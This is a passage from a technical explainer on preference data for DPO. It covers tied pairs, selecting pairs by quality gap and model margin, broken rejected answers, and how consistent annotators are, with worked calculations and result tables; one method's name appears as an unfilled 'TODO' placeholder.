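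With either tie model, training on the clear pairs plus the same tied pairs gave about the same quality as plain DPO on the clear pairs alone, and the trained models stayed closer to the reference model. Chen and colleagues explain that an ideal DPO model would keep the ratio between the two answers' probabilities in a 50/50 pair the same as in the reference model. Each tie therefore discourages the model from changing that ratio. This is useful because drifting from the reference can damage abilities that the preference data does not cover, but the best scores were no higher than a developer could get by throwing the ties away.

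Keeping the ties had its clearest effect on new pairs. Chen and colleagues built clear and tied translation pairs from another set of sentences and tested whether the Rao-Kupper formulas, applied to each model's margins, could be used to distinguish the two types. The results are for $\beta = 0.1$.

| Training | Clear pairs identified | Tied pairs identified | Standard deviation of margins on tied pairs |
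|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| Plain DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper DPO, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

A margin of 13 means near certainty. The model trained only on clear pairs strongly favoured one translation in most tied pairs, although the two translations' scores were almost equal. Discarding ties can thus leave a model with strong preferences between answers of similar quality, which matters to a developer who wants to use its margins to judge answers.

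How far this carries over to a pair like A and C is uncertain. The two closest of 32 translations will often be near-duplicates, and a tie between near-duplicates constrains a model very little. A and C differ in length and in caution, so a tie between them trains the model to treat these two differences as cancelling out. The ties also came from a metric and a language model rather than annotators. Chen and colleagues noted in 2024 that no substantial preference dataset had ties marked by annotators, and that guidelines at the time typically excluded ties.

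Chen's slides for the 2025 NeurIPS conference add a second translation test, in which ties are pairs that different metrics rank differently. These are closer to trade-offs, since each translation is better by at least one metric. In this test, the tie models did better than plain DPO on the clear pairs across all the metrics, a stronger result than the earlier finding of equal quality with less drift.

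### Tied pairs in mathematics

In mathematics, two solutions can use different steps and still reach the same correct answer. The slides describe a test on the GSM8K school problems with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which solved 70.9% of them before preference training. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and when all eight were correct, two were chosen at random as a tied pair. Training with the tie models led to better results, which Chen attributes to the model keeping more of the correct answers it already had. This explanation fits how plain DPO works, because if one of two correct solutions were marked as rejected, DPO would train the model to make that solution less likely relative to the other.

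A developer can also avoid ordering tied answers without training on the ties. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) presents GraphDPO, which compares several answers to a prompt at once. On GSM8K, it compares every correct solution with the incorrect ones but never compares two correct solutions. Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved about 87.1% of the test problems when trained with plain DPO, 88.8% with PRO, which puts all the answers in a strict order, and 92.4% with GraphDPO. GraphDPO differs from PRO both in leaving tied answers unordered and in another change to the loss, so the share of the gain due to ties is unclear. The result suggests that leaving correct solutions unordered may be enough, without also training the model to bring their margins together.

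### Gains from the threshold alone

TODO, the method from Guo and colleagues, also uses the Rao-Kupper formulas, with a threshold of 0.5. They drew sets of 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback in which 0, 10, 20 or 30% were ties (pairs whose answers had the same quality score). They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on each set and tested whether the models preferred the better answer in new pairs without ties. TODO was more accurate than DPO on pairs from the same source and on RewardBench, and did better on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

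TODO also beat DPO on ordinary data without ties. There, the two methods differ only in TODO's threshold, which makes training push harder on every pair until the chosen answer has a larger lead. Guo and colleagues interpret the threshold as allowing for noisy labels. Because TODO gains even without ties, a developer cannot attribute all of its advantage on the mixed data to the information in ties. A fair test would train the same method, with the same threshold, on the same set of pairs with clear winners, once with the ties added and once without.

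### Ties between good answers and ties between bad ones

Suppose two answers to the question about the president both name Zuma. A reader may call them a tie, just as another reader does with A and C. A bare "tie" label is the same in both cases and, like any comparison, doesn't show whether the answers are good or poor.

*When Labelers Stay Silent*, an ICML 2026 paper, proposes letting annotators "stay silent", or declare a tie, when they cannot reliably tell two answers apart. Its lay summary describes sorting these ties into "both good" and "both bad" to give the model richer guidance. Sorting adds information about how good the answers are, which comparisons otherwise lack. A developer could keep or raise the probability of both answers after a both-good tie and lower the probability of both after a both-bad tie.

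Each use has a risk that earlier experiments help explain. Raising the probability of both answers amounts to imitation, and Geng and colleagues found that imitating answers can make a model worse if it already writes better ones. "Good" therefore has to mean good compared with what the model in training already writes. Lowering the probability of both answers shifts probability to other answers without specifying which, and this is how likelihood displacement can do harm. A both-bad label on the two Zuma answers would be more useful if it came with an answer that names Ramaphosa.

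The paper's boldest claim is that small language models can provide better supervision than large models or human experts who must always choose, provided the training method takes the small models' ties into account. The abstract gives no figures for this, but a calculation with the Rao-Kupper model shows why it is plausible. At a gap of 0.5 and a threshold of 1, a labeller who must choose and guesses on ties is right 60% of the time. If the same labeller may declare ties, 67% of the remaining choices are right. At a gap of 2, allowing ties raises the share from 84% to 94%. A weak labeller that declares many ties may therefore pick winners more accurately than a stronger one that must always choose.

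However, the comparison changes both the judge and the available answers, because only the small models are allowed to declare ties. It supports giving labellers a tie option, but it does not show that a small model judges better than an expert who has the same option.

### Inferring ties from the model margin

Most existing datasets have no tie labels. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, try to infer during training whether each label is correct, reversed or effectively a tie. Their method does not need new annotations:

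1. It computes the model margin of each pair and standardizes it by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. The result is $z$.
2. It gives each pair three weights that add up to one. A high $z$ favours "clean", meaning that the label is right, and a low $z$ favours "flip", meaning that the label is reversed. A $z$ near zero favours "tie".
3. It mixes three losses according to these weights. The clean loss is that of ordinary DPO, the flip loss is DPO with the answers swapped, and the tie loss penalizes a margin away from zero in either direction.
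4. It uses ordinary DPO at the start of training, when the margins contain little information. Later it applies the mixture more strongly the more one of the three weights dominates.

Written out, the weights are proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{clean}}\,e^{z/\tau_1}, \qquad \pi_{\text{flip}}\,e^{-z/\tau_1}, \qquad \pi_{\text{tie}}\,e^{-|z|/\tau_2}$$

where the $\pi$ terms are starting weights and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ control how sharply the method distinguishes the cases. For illustration, let the starting weights be equal and both $\tau$ values be 1. A pair with $z = 1$ gets a weight of 79% for clean and 11% each for flip and tie. At $z = 0$ all three weights are one third, so none dominates and the method falls back on ordinary DPO. To treat such a pair as a tie, it needs a higher starting weight for ties.

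Standardizing the margin creates another problem, because $z$ measures whether a pair is unusual for the dataset, not whether its answers are equal. If training has raised the average margin to 3, with a standard deviation of 2, a pair with a margin of zero has $z = -1.5$. In the example above, that pair gets a weight of 91% for flip, although a well-trained model should give a tie a margin of zero. The tie weight is highest for a pair with the average margin of 3, which the model orders with confidence. Other starting weights would reduce this effect but would not change what $z$ measures.

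Cho and colleagues measured win rates against ordinary DPO in 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. PLC-DPO averaged 60.5%, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method, but the gain was uneven. Trained on UltraFeedback with PLC-DPO, Qwen2.5 7B won 61.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.4% on HH-RLHF prompts, but the 1.5B version did worse than ordinary DPO, winning only 42.5% on MT-Bench and 45.8% on HH-RLHF. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the 7B model's answers on AlpacaEval 2, PLC-DPO led ROPO, a method that filters out suspicious labels, by only 0.25 points. Since PLC-DPO also corrects reversed labels, these results don't show how much its treatment of ties contributes.

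Cho and colleagues also tested the weights on artificial ties and on human disagreement, and report that the weights remained stable and distinguished reversed labels from weak preferences. But their tie category includes pairs where the model's margin gives too little evidence either way, so a high tie weight does not show that people would find the answers equal. Asking annotators whether they do is likely to work better than inferring it from the margin.

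### Ties as a way to avoid effort

Offering a tie option also has a drawback, because annotators may choose it to avoid reading. They might, for example, click "about the same" instead of spending several minutes comparing two long proofs. The experiments by Chen, by Guo and by Liu, Ge and Zhu cannot show how often this happens, because their ties came from metrics or language models.

Annotators who want to avoid effort can also do so on a form without a tie option, by picking an answer at random. Suppose they skip 20% of pairs this way and judge the rest as in the Rao-Kupper model with a threshold of 1. The table gives the gap a developer would infer from many labels on pairs with a true gap of 2, using the Rao-Kupper model for the form with a tie option and the Bradley-Terry model for the form without one.

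| Share of pairs skipped | With a tie option | Without a tie option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| 20% | 1.42 | 1.23 |

Skipping shrinks the gap whether or not the form offers a tie option. The option may well encourage skipping, but in this example annotators would have to skip 28% of pairs instead of 20% before the estimate became as poor as it is without one. The objection is therefore strong only if the option makes skipping much more common.

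Skipping does more harm if it is concentrated on difficult prompts. If annotators declare a tie between a correct proof and one with an error, the tie loss teaches the model that the error does not matter. Random choices would teach it much the same thing on average. But a developer can find the ties on proofs and send them to someone with more time or expertise, whereas they cannot tell a random choice from a considered one. A tie is one annotator's verdict, which is different from a split vote between annotators who each had a clear preference.

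A developer can estimate how often annotators skip pairs by mixing in pairs with a wide gap, such as A and B. At a gap of 4 in the Rao-Kupper example, attentive annotators would declare a tie 4% of the time, and annotators who skip a fifth of their pairs would do so 23% of the time. Under Davidson's model the figures would be 19% and 35%, so a tie rate of 20% could come from careless annotators or from careful ones who are reluctant to name a winner. Comparing annotators on the same pairs makes it easier to tell which. Asking whether both answers are good or both are bad also makes a tie less of a shortcut, since an honest reply requires reading them, though a careless annotator can still click "both good" every time.

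## How large the gap should be, and what broken answers do

Advice to pick pairs with a large gap and advice to pick those with a small one can both be right, because "gap" can mean two different quantities. Studies that favour large gaps usually mean the quality gap, which is estimated by a reward model or a judge and indicates how far a developer can trust the label. Studies that favour small gaps often mean the model margin, which comes from a language model's own probabilities and indicates how much that model still has to learn from the label.

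The table combines two quality gaps with two model margins. Each cell gives the chance that an annotator picks the worse answer, according to the Bradley-Terry model, and the pair's gradient weight in DPO.

| | Small model margin (0.2) | Large model margin (3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Large quality gap (4)** | 2% wrong, weight 0.45 | 2% wrong, weight 0.05 |
| **Small quality gap (0.2)** | 45% wrong, weight 0.45 | 45% wrong, weight 0.05 |

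The top left cell suggests the hypothesis that the most useful pairs have a large quality gap and a small model margin. A (Ramaphosa, with advice to check) and B (Zuma) are such a pair until the model learns who the president is. The pair then moves to the top right cell and has little further effect.

A and C (the bare "Ramaphosa") belong in the bottom row, where a single label may reflect only one annotator's whim. If the model already strongly favours caveats, a vote for A has little effect, but a vote for C has a margin of −3 and a weight of 0.95. An even mix of votes would therefore move the model back towards neutrality.

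In DPO every margin is zero before training, so the whole dataset starts in the left column. Anyone selecting pairs by margin in advance has to measure the margin another way, and the choice of measure matters a lot.

### Subtracting the margin from the gap

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, tested a rule close to this hypothesis. At DPO's ideal solution, each pair's model margin equals its quality gap, so they score a pair by how far the margin still has to go:

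$$M_{AP} = |r_w - r_l| - |m|$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are a reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers, and $m$ is the model margin. A pair scores low if the quality gap and the margin are both large or both small. Selecting by a large quality gap alone would keep the pairs where both are large, and selecting by a small margin alone would keep those where both are small.

The margin before training is the one used in SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers, so a large margin means that the chosen answer's wording is already more likely under the model. The constant $\beta$ weights this margin against the quality gap. If $\beta$ is very small, the ranking depends only on the quality gap, and if it is very large, only on the margin, so developers have to tune it.

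The absolute values guard against wrong labels. In one pair from SimPO's dataset, the reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 points higher than the correct one, while the language model favoured the correct one by 5.5. Without the absolute values, the pair would score $6.2 - (-5.5) = 11.7$, nearly seven times the average. With them, it scores 0.7, below average. But the formula treats a pair the same way when the label is right and the model strongly favours the wrong answer, so a model that confidently names Zuma as president would lose pairs that could correct it.

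Huang and colleagues kept the 40% of pairs with the highest scores, about 24,000, and trained a Llama and a Gemma model on them. Training on these pairs instead of a random 40% raised length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for Llama and 6.2 for Gemma. It also beat training on pairs selected by either term alone. In a second test, they selected 10,000 newly generated pairs, either by the combined score or by the quality gap alone, and added them to an existing set. The combined score did better by nearly 3 points for Llama but by less than 1 for Gemma. For Llama with DPO, adding 10,000 ordinary UltraFeedback prompts worked about as well as adding the selected pairs (42.7% against 42.8%).

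### Keeping pairs with two large margins

The rule in Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, looks like the opposite, since it keeps pairs whose quality gap and model margin are *both* large. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs, then computed its margin on the whole dataset. They convert the gap and the margin into two probabilities that the label is right, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and combine them as if they were independent evidence:

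$$p = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Two values of 0.8 give 0.94, while 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.5, so a pair needs support from both sources to rank highly.

The table shows win rates, judged by GPT-4, for a 3-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on 2,000 pairs selected in different ways. TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts, and HH contains dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness.

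| Pairs selected | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest quality gap | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Quality gap near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Largest model margin | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Model margin near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative model margin | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Both large | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

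Pairs with a margin near zero did worse than random pairs on all three datasets, which counts against choosing pairs by a small margin alone. The comparison has no group with both a large quality gap and a near-zero margin, so it does not directly test the top left cell.

The two rules conflict less than they seem to, because the margins come from different models. Deng and colleagues measure the margin on a model already trained on 2,000 other pairs. A large margin there means the label is consistent with those pairs, which is evidence that it is right. They then train a separate model, which starts with a margin of zero and has not yet learned any of these preferences. Huang and colleagues measure the margin on the model they are going to train, before it has seen any pairs, so a large margin reflects a preference the model already has.

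A second score is useful because reward models disagree. Deng and colleagues found that the quality gap correlated only weakly with their model margin, and that some pairs with a very large gap under one strong reward model were ambiguous under another. With 8-billion-parameter models, however, combining the two scores beat the better score alone by only 0.2 to 1.3 points on AlpacaEval 2.

### When a pair's value depends on the model

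Whether a pair teaches anything new depends on what the model already knows. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, made this measurable by asking how training on one pair affects a model's loss on other pairs. They use an approximation known as an influence function:

$$I(d) = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(d)$$

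The first gradient is of the average loss on a set of validation pairs, and the second is of the loss on the training pair $d$. If they point the same way, a training step on $d$ also lowers the validation loss. Both depend on the model's current parameters $\theta$, so the same pair can help one model and harm another.

They sorted 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two small models on each third. Only the middle third led to steady improvement. Low-influence pairs made the models worse at ordering new pairs. With high-influence pairs, the loss on new pairs first fell and then rose, even as the average margin kept growing. For example, suppose two pairs each have a margin of 1 and training changes the margins to 5 and −1. The average margin doubles to 2, but the average loss rises from 0.31 to 0.66 because the second pair is now in the wrong order.

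Computing exact influence for 5,000 pairs took about 10 hours with a 1-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace it with two scores that took 5 minutes to compute. One is the model margin after a short round of DPO. The other is the difference between the model's loss on a pair and the loss of a copy trained on the validation pairs. They keep pairs in the middle range of both scores, then train the model again on those pairs.

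They also tested the score from Huang and colleagues. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval against each model as it was before preference training.

| Selection | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random, 64% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| Reward-model filter, 64% | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| Quality gap minus margin | 80.9% | 71.1% |
| Middle range of both scores, 64% | 87.1% | 71.5% |

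Subtracting the margin worked better than an ordinary reward-model filter for Qwen but worse for Llama, so the evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. Llama scored 61.2% when trained on the pairs the middle-range rule had discarded, far below its score when trained on all the data.

Zhang and colleagues report that the selected pairs overlapped more between models of the same family than between models of different families. So the scores depend on the model, but a pair's value is probably partly shared across models. Deng and colleagues selected a tenth of the data partly by a small Llama model's margins, and Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B performed better when trained on that tenth than on the full set.

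With the two earlier methods that select by margin, there are now five rules. They differ mainly in which model supplies the margin.

| Rule | Where the margin comes from | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | The model in training, before it sees any pairs | Large quality gap, margin near zero |
| Deng and colleagues | A small model after DPO on 2,000 pairs | Large quality gap, large margin |
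| Zhang and colleagues | The model in training, after a short round of DPO | Middle of the range |
| Selective DPO | Models trained on the other half of the data | Largest margins |
| Implicit reward gap | A separate model after DPO | Lowest margins, including negative ones |

Only the last rule deliberately selects pairs with strongly negative margins, and in tests by Deng and colleagues such pairs did far worse than random ones on all three datasets. The evidence for choosing pairs with a large quality gap is stronger than the evidence for choosing pairs with a small margin. A small margin justifies keeping a pair only if it comes from the model being trained and another source confirms the label.

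### The quality of the chosen answer

Two poor answers can have the same quality gap and model margin as two good ones. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that how good the answers are matters more than the size of the gap. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on pairs from UltraFeedback, using a reward model's scores to vary the quality of the chosen answers and the size of the gap separately. Before this training, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7%.

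| What changed | Average score of chosen answers | Average gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen answers, wide gap | −5.15 → −2.98 | 3.45 → 3.54 | 24.3% → 33.0% |
| Better chosen answers, narrow gap | −6.59 → −3.56 | 1.49 → 1.34 | 21.3% → 28.4% |
| Wider gap, same chosen answers | −2.98 | 1.92 → 3.54 | 31.6% → 33.0% |
| Wider gap, same chosen answers | −3.56 | 1.34 → 4.51 | 28.4% → 29.2% |

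Improving the chosen answers raised the win rate by 7 to 9 points, while widening the gap with the same chosen answers raised it by about 1 point. The narrowest average gap was still 1.34, so the experiment shows only that widening an adequate gap helps little, not that near-ties work as well as clear pairs.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen answers limit what the model can learn. This seems to contradict the delta learning study, in which a model improved by learning from two answers that were both weaker than its own. Pan and colleagues' own data partly resolve the conflict. They sorted the answers to each prompt into five levels of quality, and training the model to prefer a low-quality answer to the worst one still raised the win rate from 12.7% to 25.8%. Training it to prefer the best answer to the worst raised the win rate to 36.5%, so more than half of that gain was possible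 without good chosen answers. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the low-over-worst pairs produced a gain of 2.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the best-over-worst pairs.

Their theory also leaves room for a model to surpass the chosen answers. If the chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the model with the lowest DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

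Suppose the reference model and the rejected answers both name the right president half the time, and the chosen answers do so 60% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model is right 60% of the time, the same as the chosen answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common value, the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power and the model is right 98% of the time. Real training stops well short of this ideal solution, but the formula shows how a small advantage in the data can become a large one in the model.

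The ceiling is more plausible if the model in training keeps writing the rejected answers itself. At first all gradient weights are close to one half, so the push against the rejected answers is an average of $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the model's own outputs. That average is always zero because the model's probabilities add up to one. Training then roughly amounts to imitating the chosen answers, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. In the experiment, this form of DPO reached 37.6% on UltraFeedback, and plain imitation of the same chosen answers reached 35.8%. A developer who collects rejected answers this way therefore needs chosen answers better than those the model already writes.

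### Choosing the worst of many answers

A common way to get both a good chosen answer and a wide gap is to sample several answers from the model, score them with a reward model and pair the best with the worst. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that going from 5 to 200 samples per prompt did not steadily improve the trained model and sometimes made it worse, even though more samples should give better chosen answers.

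To find out why, they treated the 200 scores for each prompt as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. They picked seven answers: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those with scores closest to $\mu$, $\mu \pm \sigma$ and $\mu \pm 2\sigma$. These give 21 possible pairings, and they trained each of four models on all of them.

The best results came from pairing a chosen answer at the top or at $\mu + 2\sigma$ with a rejected answer at $\mu - 2\sigma$ instead of the lowest one. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, pairing $\mu + 2\sigma$ with $\mu - 2\sigma$ gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than the usual pairing of the best and worst answers. A narrower pairing of $\mu + 2\sigma$ with $\mu + \sigma$ gave only 34.6%. These results again support a wide quality gap, but not the widest available.

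Training on pairs of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers also produced the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. A low loss shows only that the model can tell the two answers apart. Deng and colleagues found that models learned pairs with strongly negative margins as fast as those with strongly positive ones, even though training on the negative pairs made the models much worse.

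Broken answers may explain part of the problem with using the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one. Suppose a model produces a broken answer 1% of the time and the reward model always ranks it last. The rejected answer is then broken in about 5% of pairs when it is chosen from 5 samples, and in about 87% when it is chosen from 200. Some of the lowest-scoring answers may also be good ones that the reward model has misjudged, and the results do not separate these two causes.

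In practice, Xiao and colleagues use the best of all the samples as the chosen answer and the worst of a random five as the rejected one. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$, though in a normal distribution it averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. With this rule, drawing more samples improved the trained models, up to a point.

### What broken answers do to training

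A pair with one broken answer has a reliable label, but the model soon learns to tell the two answers apart. In the pair of A and D, D repeats the question until it hits the length limit. If D is 1,000 tokens long, lowering the log-probability of each token by 0.05 lowers the total by 50. With $\beta = 0.1$ this adds 5 to the margin, and the gradient weight drops below 0.01. The pair has then moved to the top right of the two-by-two table. If a fifth of the dataset consists of such pairs, the developer pays for the whole dataset but soon trains mostly on the other four fifths. A smaller $\beta$ lets these pairs contribute to training for longer, since the same change at $\beta = 0.01$ gives a margin of 0.5 and a weight of 0.38.

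While the pair is still active, training on it rewards any surface cue that distinguishes an intact answer from a broken one. Suppose A names the right president, ends properly and doesn't repeat itself, while D fails on all three. A reward model trained only on this pair gives the three features equal credit. If it learns a total gap of 4, each feature is worth 1.33 points. B names the wrong president but ends properly and doesn't repeat itself, so it gets two thirds of the credit. The model would then predict that 79% of annotators prefer A to B, compared with 98% if it had given all the credit to the name.

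The surface cue depends on how the rejected answer is broken. Endless repetition makes it long, so the model can learn to favour short answers. Truncation can have the opposite effect because it makes the rejected answer short.

If both answers are broken, the label is arbitrary. Annotators have no basis for ranking D against an answer that stops after "The South", but DPO gives the pair the same starting weight as any other. The quality gap is near zero and the chosen answer is very poor, so training can make a very poor answer more likely. A minimum score for the chosen answer, like the one used to build UltraMix, would remove such pairs.

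For pairs that teach content, a good wrong answer is more useful than a broken one. *HPS* (2025) takes this idea furthest, with a loss whose ideal solution maximizes the preferred answer's lead over the rejected answer with the highest reward. If the preferred answer leads that one, it also leads all the worse ones, including the broken ones. It can lead a broken answer without leading a good wrong one.

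### When a broken rejected answer is useful

Broken answers are worth including when the model itself produces them. Lowering the probability of an answer the model would never write has no visible effect, but if one output in a hundred gets stuck in a loop, training against loops fixes a real fault. Imitating good text may not fix it alone, because each repetition in a loop makes the next one more likely, and good text contains no examples of loops to avoid.

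Cardoso and colleagues kept looping transcriptions as rejected answers for this reason. The table gives the number of looping outputs on their 496 test pages, calculated from their reported percentages, and a transcription accuracy score from 0 to 1. All five models had already learned by imitation.

| Model | Looping pages before DPO | After DPO | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2 7B | 5 | 2 | 0.928 → 0.927 |
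| Nanonets-OCR2 3B | 8 | 1 | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 8 | 5 | 0.904 → 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 16 | 7 | 0.819 → 0.793 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 80 | 20 | 0.640 → 0.654 |

Loops became rarer in every model. For the three best models the change is only 3 to 7 pages, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but Gemma's drop from 80 pages to 20 is unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy barely changed except in the smaller Qwen model, where it fell. Even rare loops cause problems, because a looping model keeps writing until it reaches the length limit and slows down other requests on the same machine.

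Sampling rejected answers from the model being trained is a simple way to get the right number of broken ones, provided the number of samples per prompt stays small, because the pairs that train against a failure become rarer as the failure does. When an answer gets stuck in a loop, a developer can avoid rewarding other surface cues by pairing it with an answer that has the same text up to the start of the loop and then continues normally.

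## Whether an annotator would choose the same answer again

In the calculations so far, the chance of a wrong label came from the Bradley-Terry model and an assumed quality gap. A developer can also measure the randomness in labels by showing an annotator the same pairs again, with the first choices hidden. The repeat rate is the share of pairs on which the two choices match, and it measures how stable the annotator's choices are. An annotator who picks at random has a repeat rate of about 50%, so 60% is a poor result.

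### A repeat test over three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether annotators repeat their choices. To find out whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on personal information about them, the study had participants compare two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to facts about the participant and one without. They could rate either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or rate the two about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of their pairs again.

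| First choice | Same answer preferred again | Repeat rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

These people changed their choice on about a third of the pairs, although the answers were not near-duplicates. A language model had ranked 100 candidate pairs for each participant, and the study used the 15 whose answers differed most in substance because of the personal information.

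The table suggests that preference strength predicts stability, but the sample is too small to establish this. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two rates would run from about −7 to +37 percentage points. Since each person contributed several comparisons, the real uncertainty is greater.

### From a repeat rate to a choice probability

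A repeat rate of 74% does not mean that 26% of the labels are wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that an annotator picks the answer they would pick more often if they judged the pair many times. The two choices match if the annotator picks that answer both times or neither time, so the repeat rate is

$$R = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2R-1}}{2}$$

This gives a $p$ of about 0.85 for "much better", about 0.71 for "slightly better", and 0.80 for all pairs together. The repeat rate is lower than $p$ because the annotator can give the less likely answer either time. In the Bradley-Terry model, $p$ values of 0.85 and 0.71 correspond to gaps of about 1.7 and 0.9.

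The formula assumes that the two choices are independent and that $p$ stays the same between them. If people remember their first choice and stick to it, the repeat rate and the estimate of $p$ are both too high. If they change their minds permanently during the three days, the estimate is too low, because each choice may have been firm when they made it.

It also assumes that $p$ is the same for every pair. Suppose an annotator always picks the same answer on half of the pairs and flips a coin on the other half. The repeat rate is then 75%, which the formula converts to 0.85, but the average of $p$ is only 0.75. Showing every pair a third time would not reveal the mistake, because the annotator would pick the same answer all three times on 62.5% of pairs, the same percentage as if $p$ were 0.85 for every pair.

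Finally, the formula allows only two outcomes, but participants could also declare a tie. Someone who first preferred one answer and later called the two about the same counted as not repeating the choice. Ties made up 18% of the judgments in the main dataset. If a tie were equally likely on every repeat, participants who named a winner would have picked their usual favourite 91% of the time, instead of 80%.

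Because of the low repeat rate for "slightly better", the researchers fitted and tested their reward model on only the 291 pairs with a strong preference, out of 673 pairs with a winner. If $p$ is 0.71, every 100 "slightly better" labels contain about 42 more usual choices than unusual ones, compared with 69 for "much better". The 382 discarded labels would then have held about 44% of the total surplus of usual choices. The near-ties in the invented dataset of 10,000 pairs held only about 5%, so the case for discarding the "slightly better" labels is much weaker than the case for discarding those near-ties.

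The reward model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences correctly, which the paper describes as approaching the repeat rate of 73.9%. But a model's accuracy can exceed the repeat rate. A model that always predicted the person's usual favourite would be wrong only when the person departed from it, so its accuracy would equal the average of $p$. If the formula's other assumptions hold, that average lies between 74%, if some choices are certain and the rest are coin flips, and 85%, if $p$ is the same on every pair.

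### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

A repeat rate shows how often people change their choices but not why. Survey researchers have studied the reasons since the 1960s. In 1964 Philip Converse found that, on several political issues, many people gave close to random answers when asked the same question months apart. He concluded that these people had no opinion but had answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

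Psychologists later described a milder problem, in which someone has relevant values but no existing preference, and constructs one from whatever considerations come to mind. Suppose an annotator compares A, which names Ramaphosa and advises checking recent sources, with C, which only names him. The annotator might choose A on Monday after thinking about outdated information, then C on Thursday after thinking about brevity.

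In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to training data by sorting annotators' responses into four types and recommending a different treatment for each. Their examples come from PRISM, which is also the source of the question about the South African president. PRISM's participants scored answers on a 100-point scale, and some scored an identical answer more than once.

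| Type | What it means | Example of repeated scores | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but responds because the task requires it | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude the response or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a judgment on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the response with caution |
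| Measurement artifact | The response reflects a problem with the task, such as careless reading | A reply that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the form or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, though it may not be fully settled | A reply that agrees with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Use the response for training |

The researchers looked for cases in which a participant had given scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. They found 44 cases, with an average difference of 35 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference.

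These proportions do not show how common each type is in preference data, because the researchers selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent. The cases are also ratings, and a rating can change without changing which answer the annotator prefers. Someone who scores one answer 87 and later 54 would still prefer it both times to an answer they always score 30. The researchers also matched the prompt, the answer and the model but did not require the earlier conversation to match, so differences in that conversation could explain some of the changes.

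The classification depends on the researchers' judgment. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks. One of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so this pattern follows partly from the method and is weaker support for the four types than it seems. An annotator could also have given a polite greeting a score of 10 by a slip of the mouse.

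The paper also does not settle how often PRISM participants contradict themselves. Its main table reports score differences of at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs of similar items (19.9%), but an appendix reports a rate of about 55% at the same similarity threshold. More than half of the 136 pairs also drop out when the paper later requires the two answers to be identical. The score differences in those pairs may not be contradictions, because different answers may deserve different scores.

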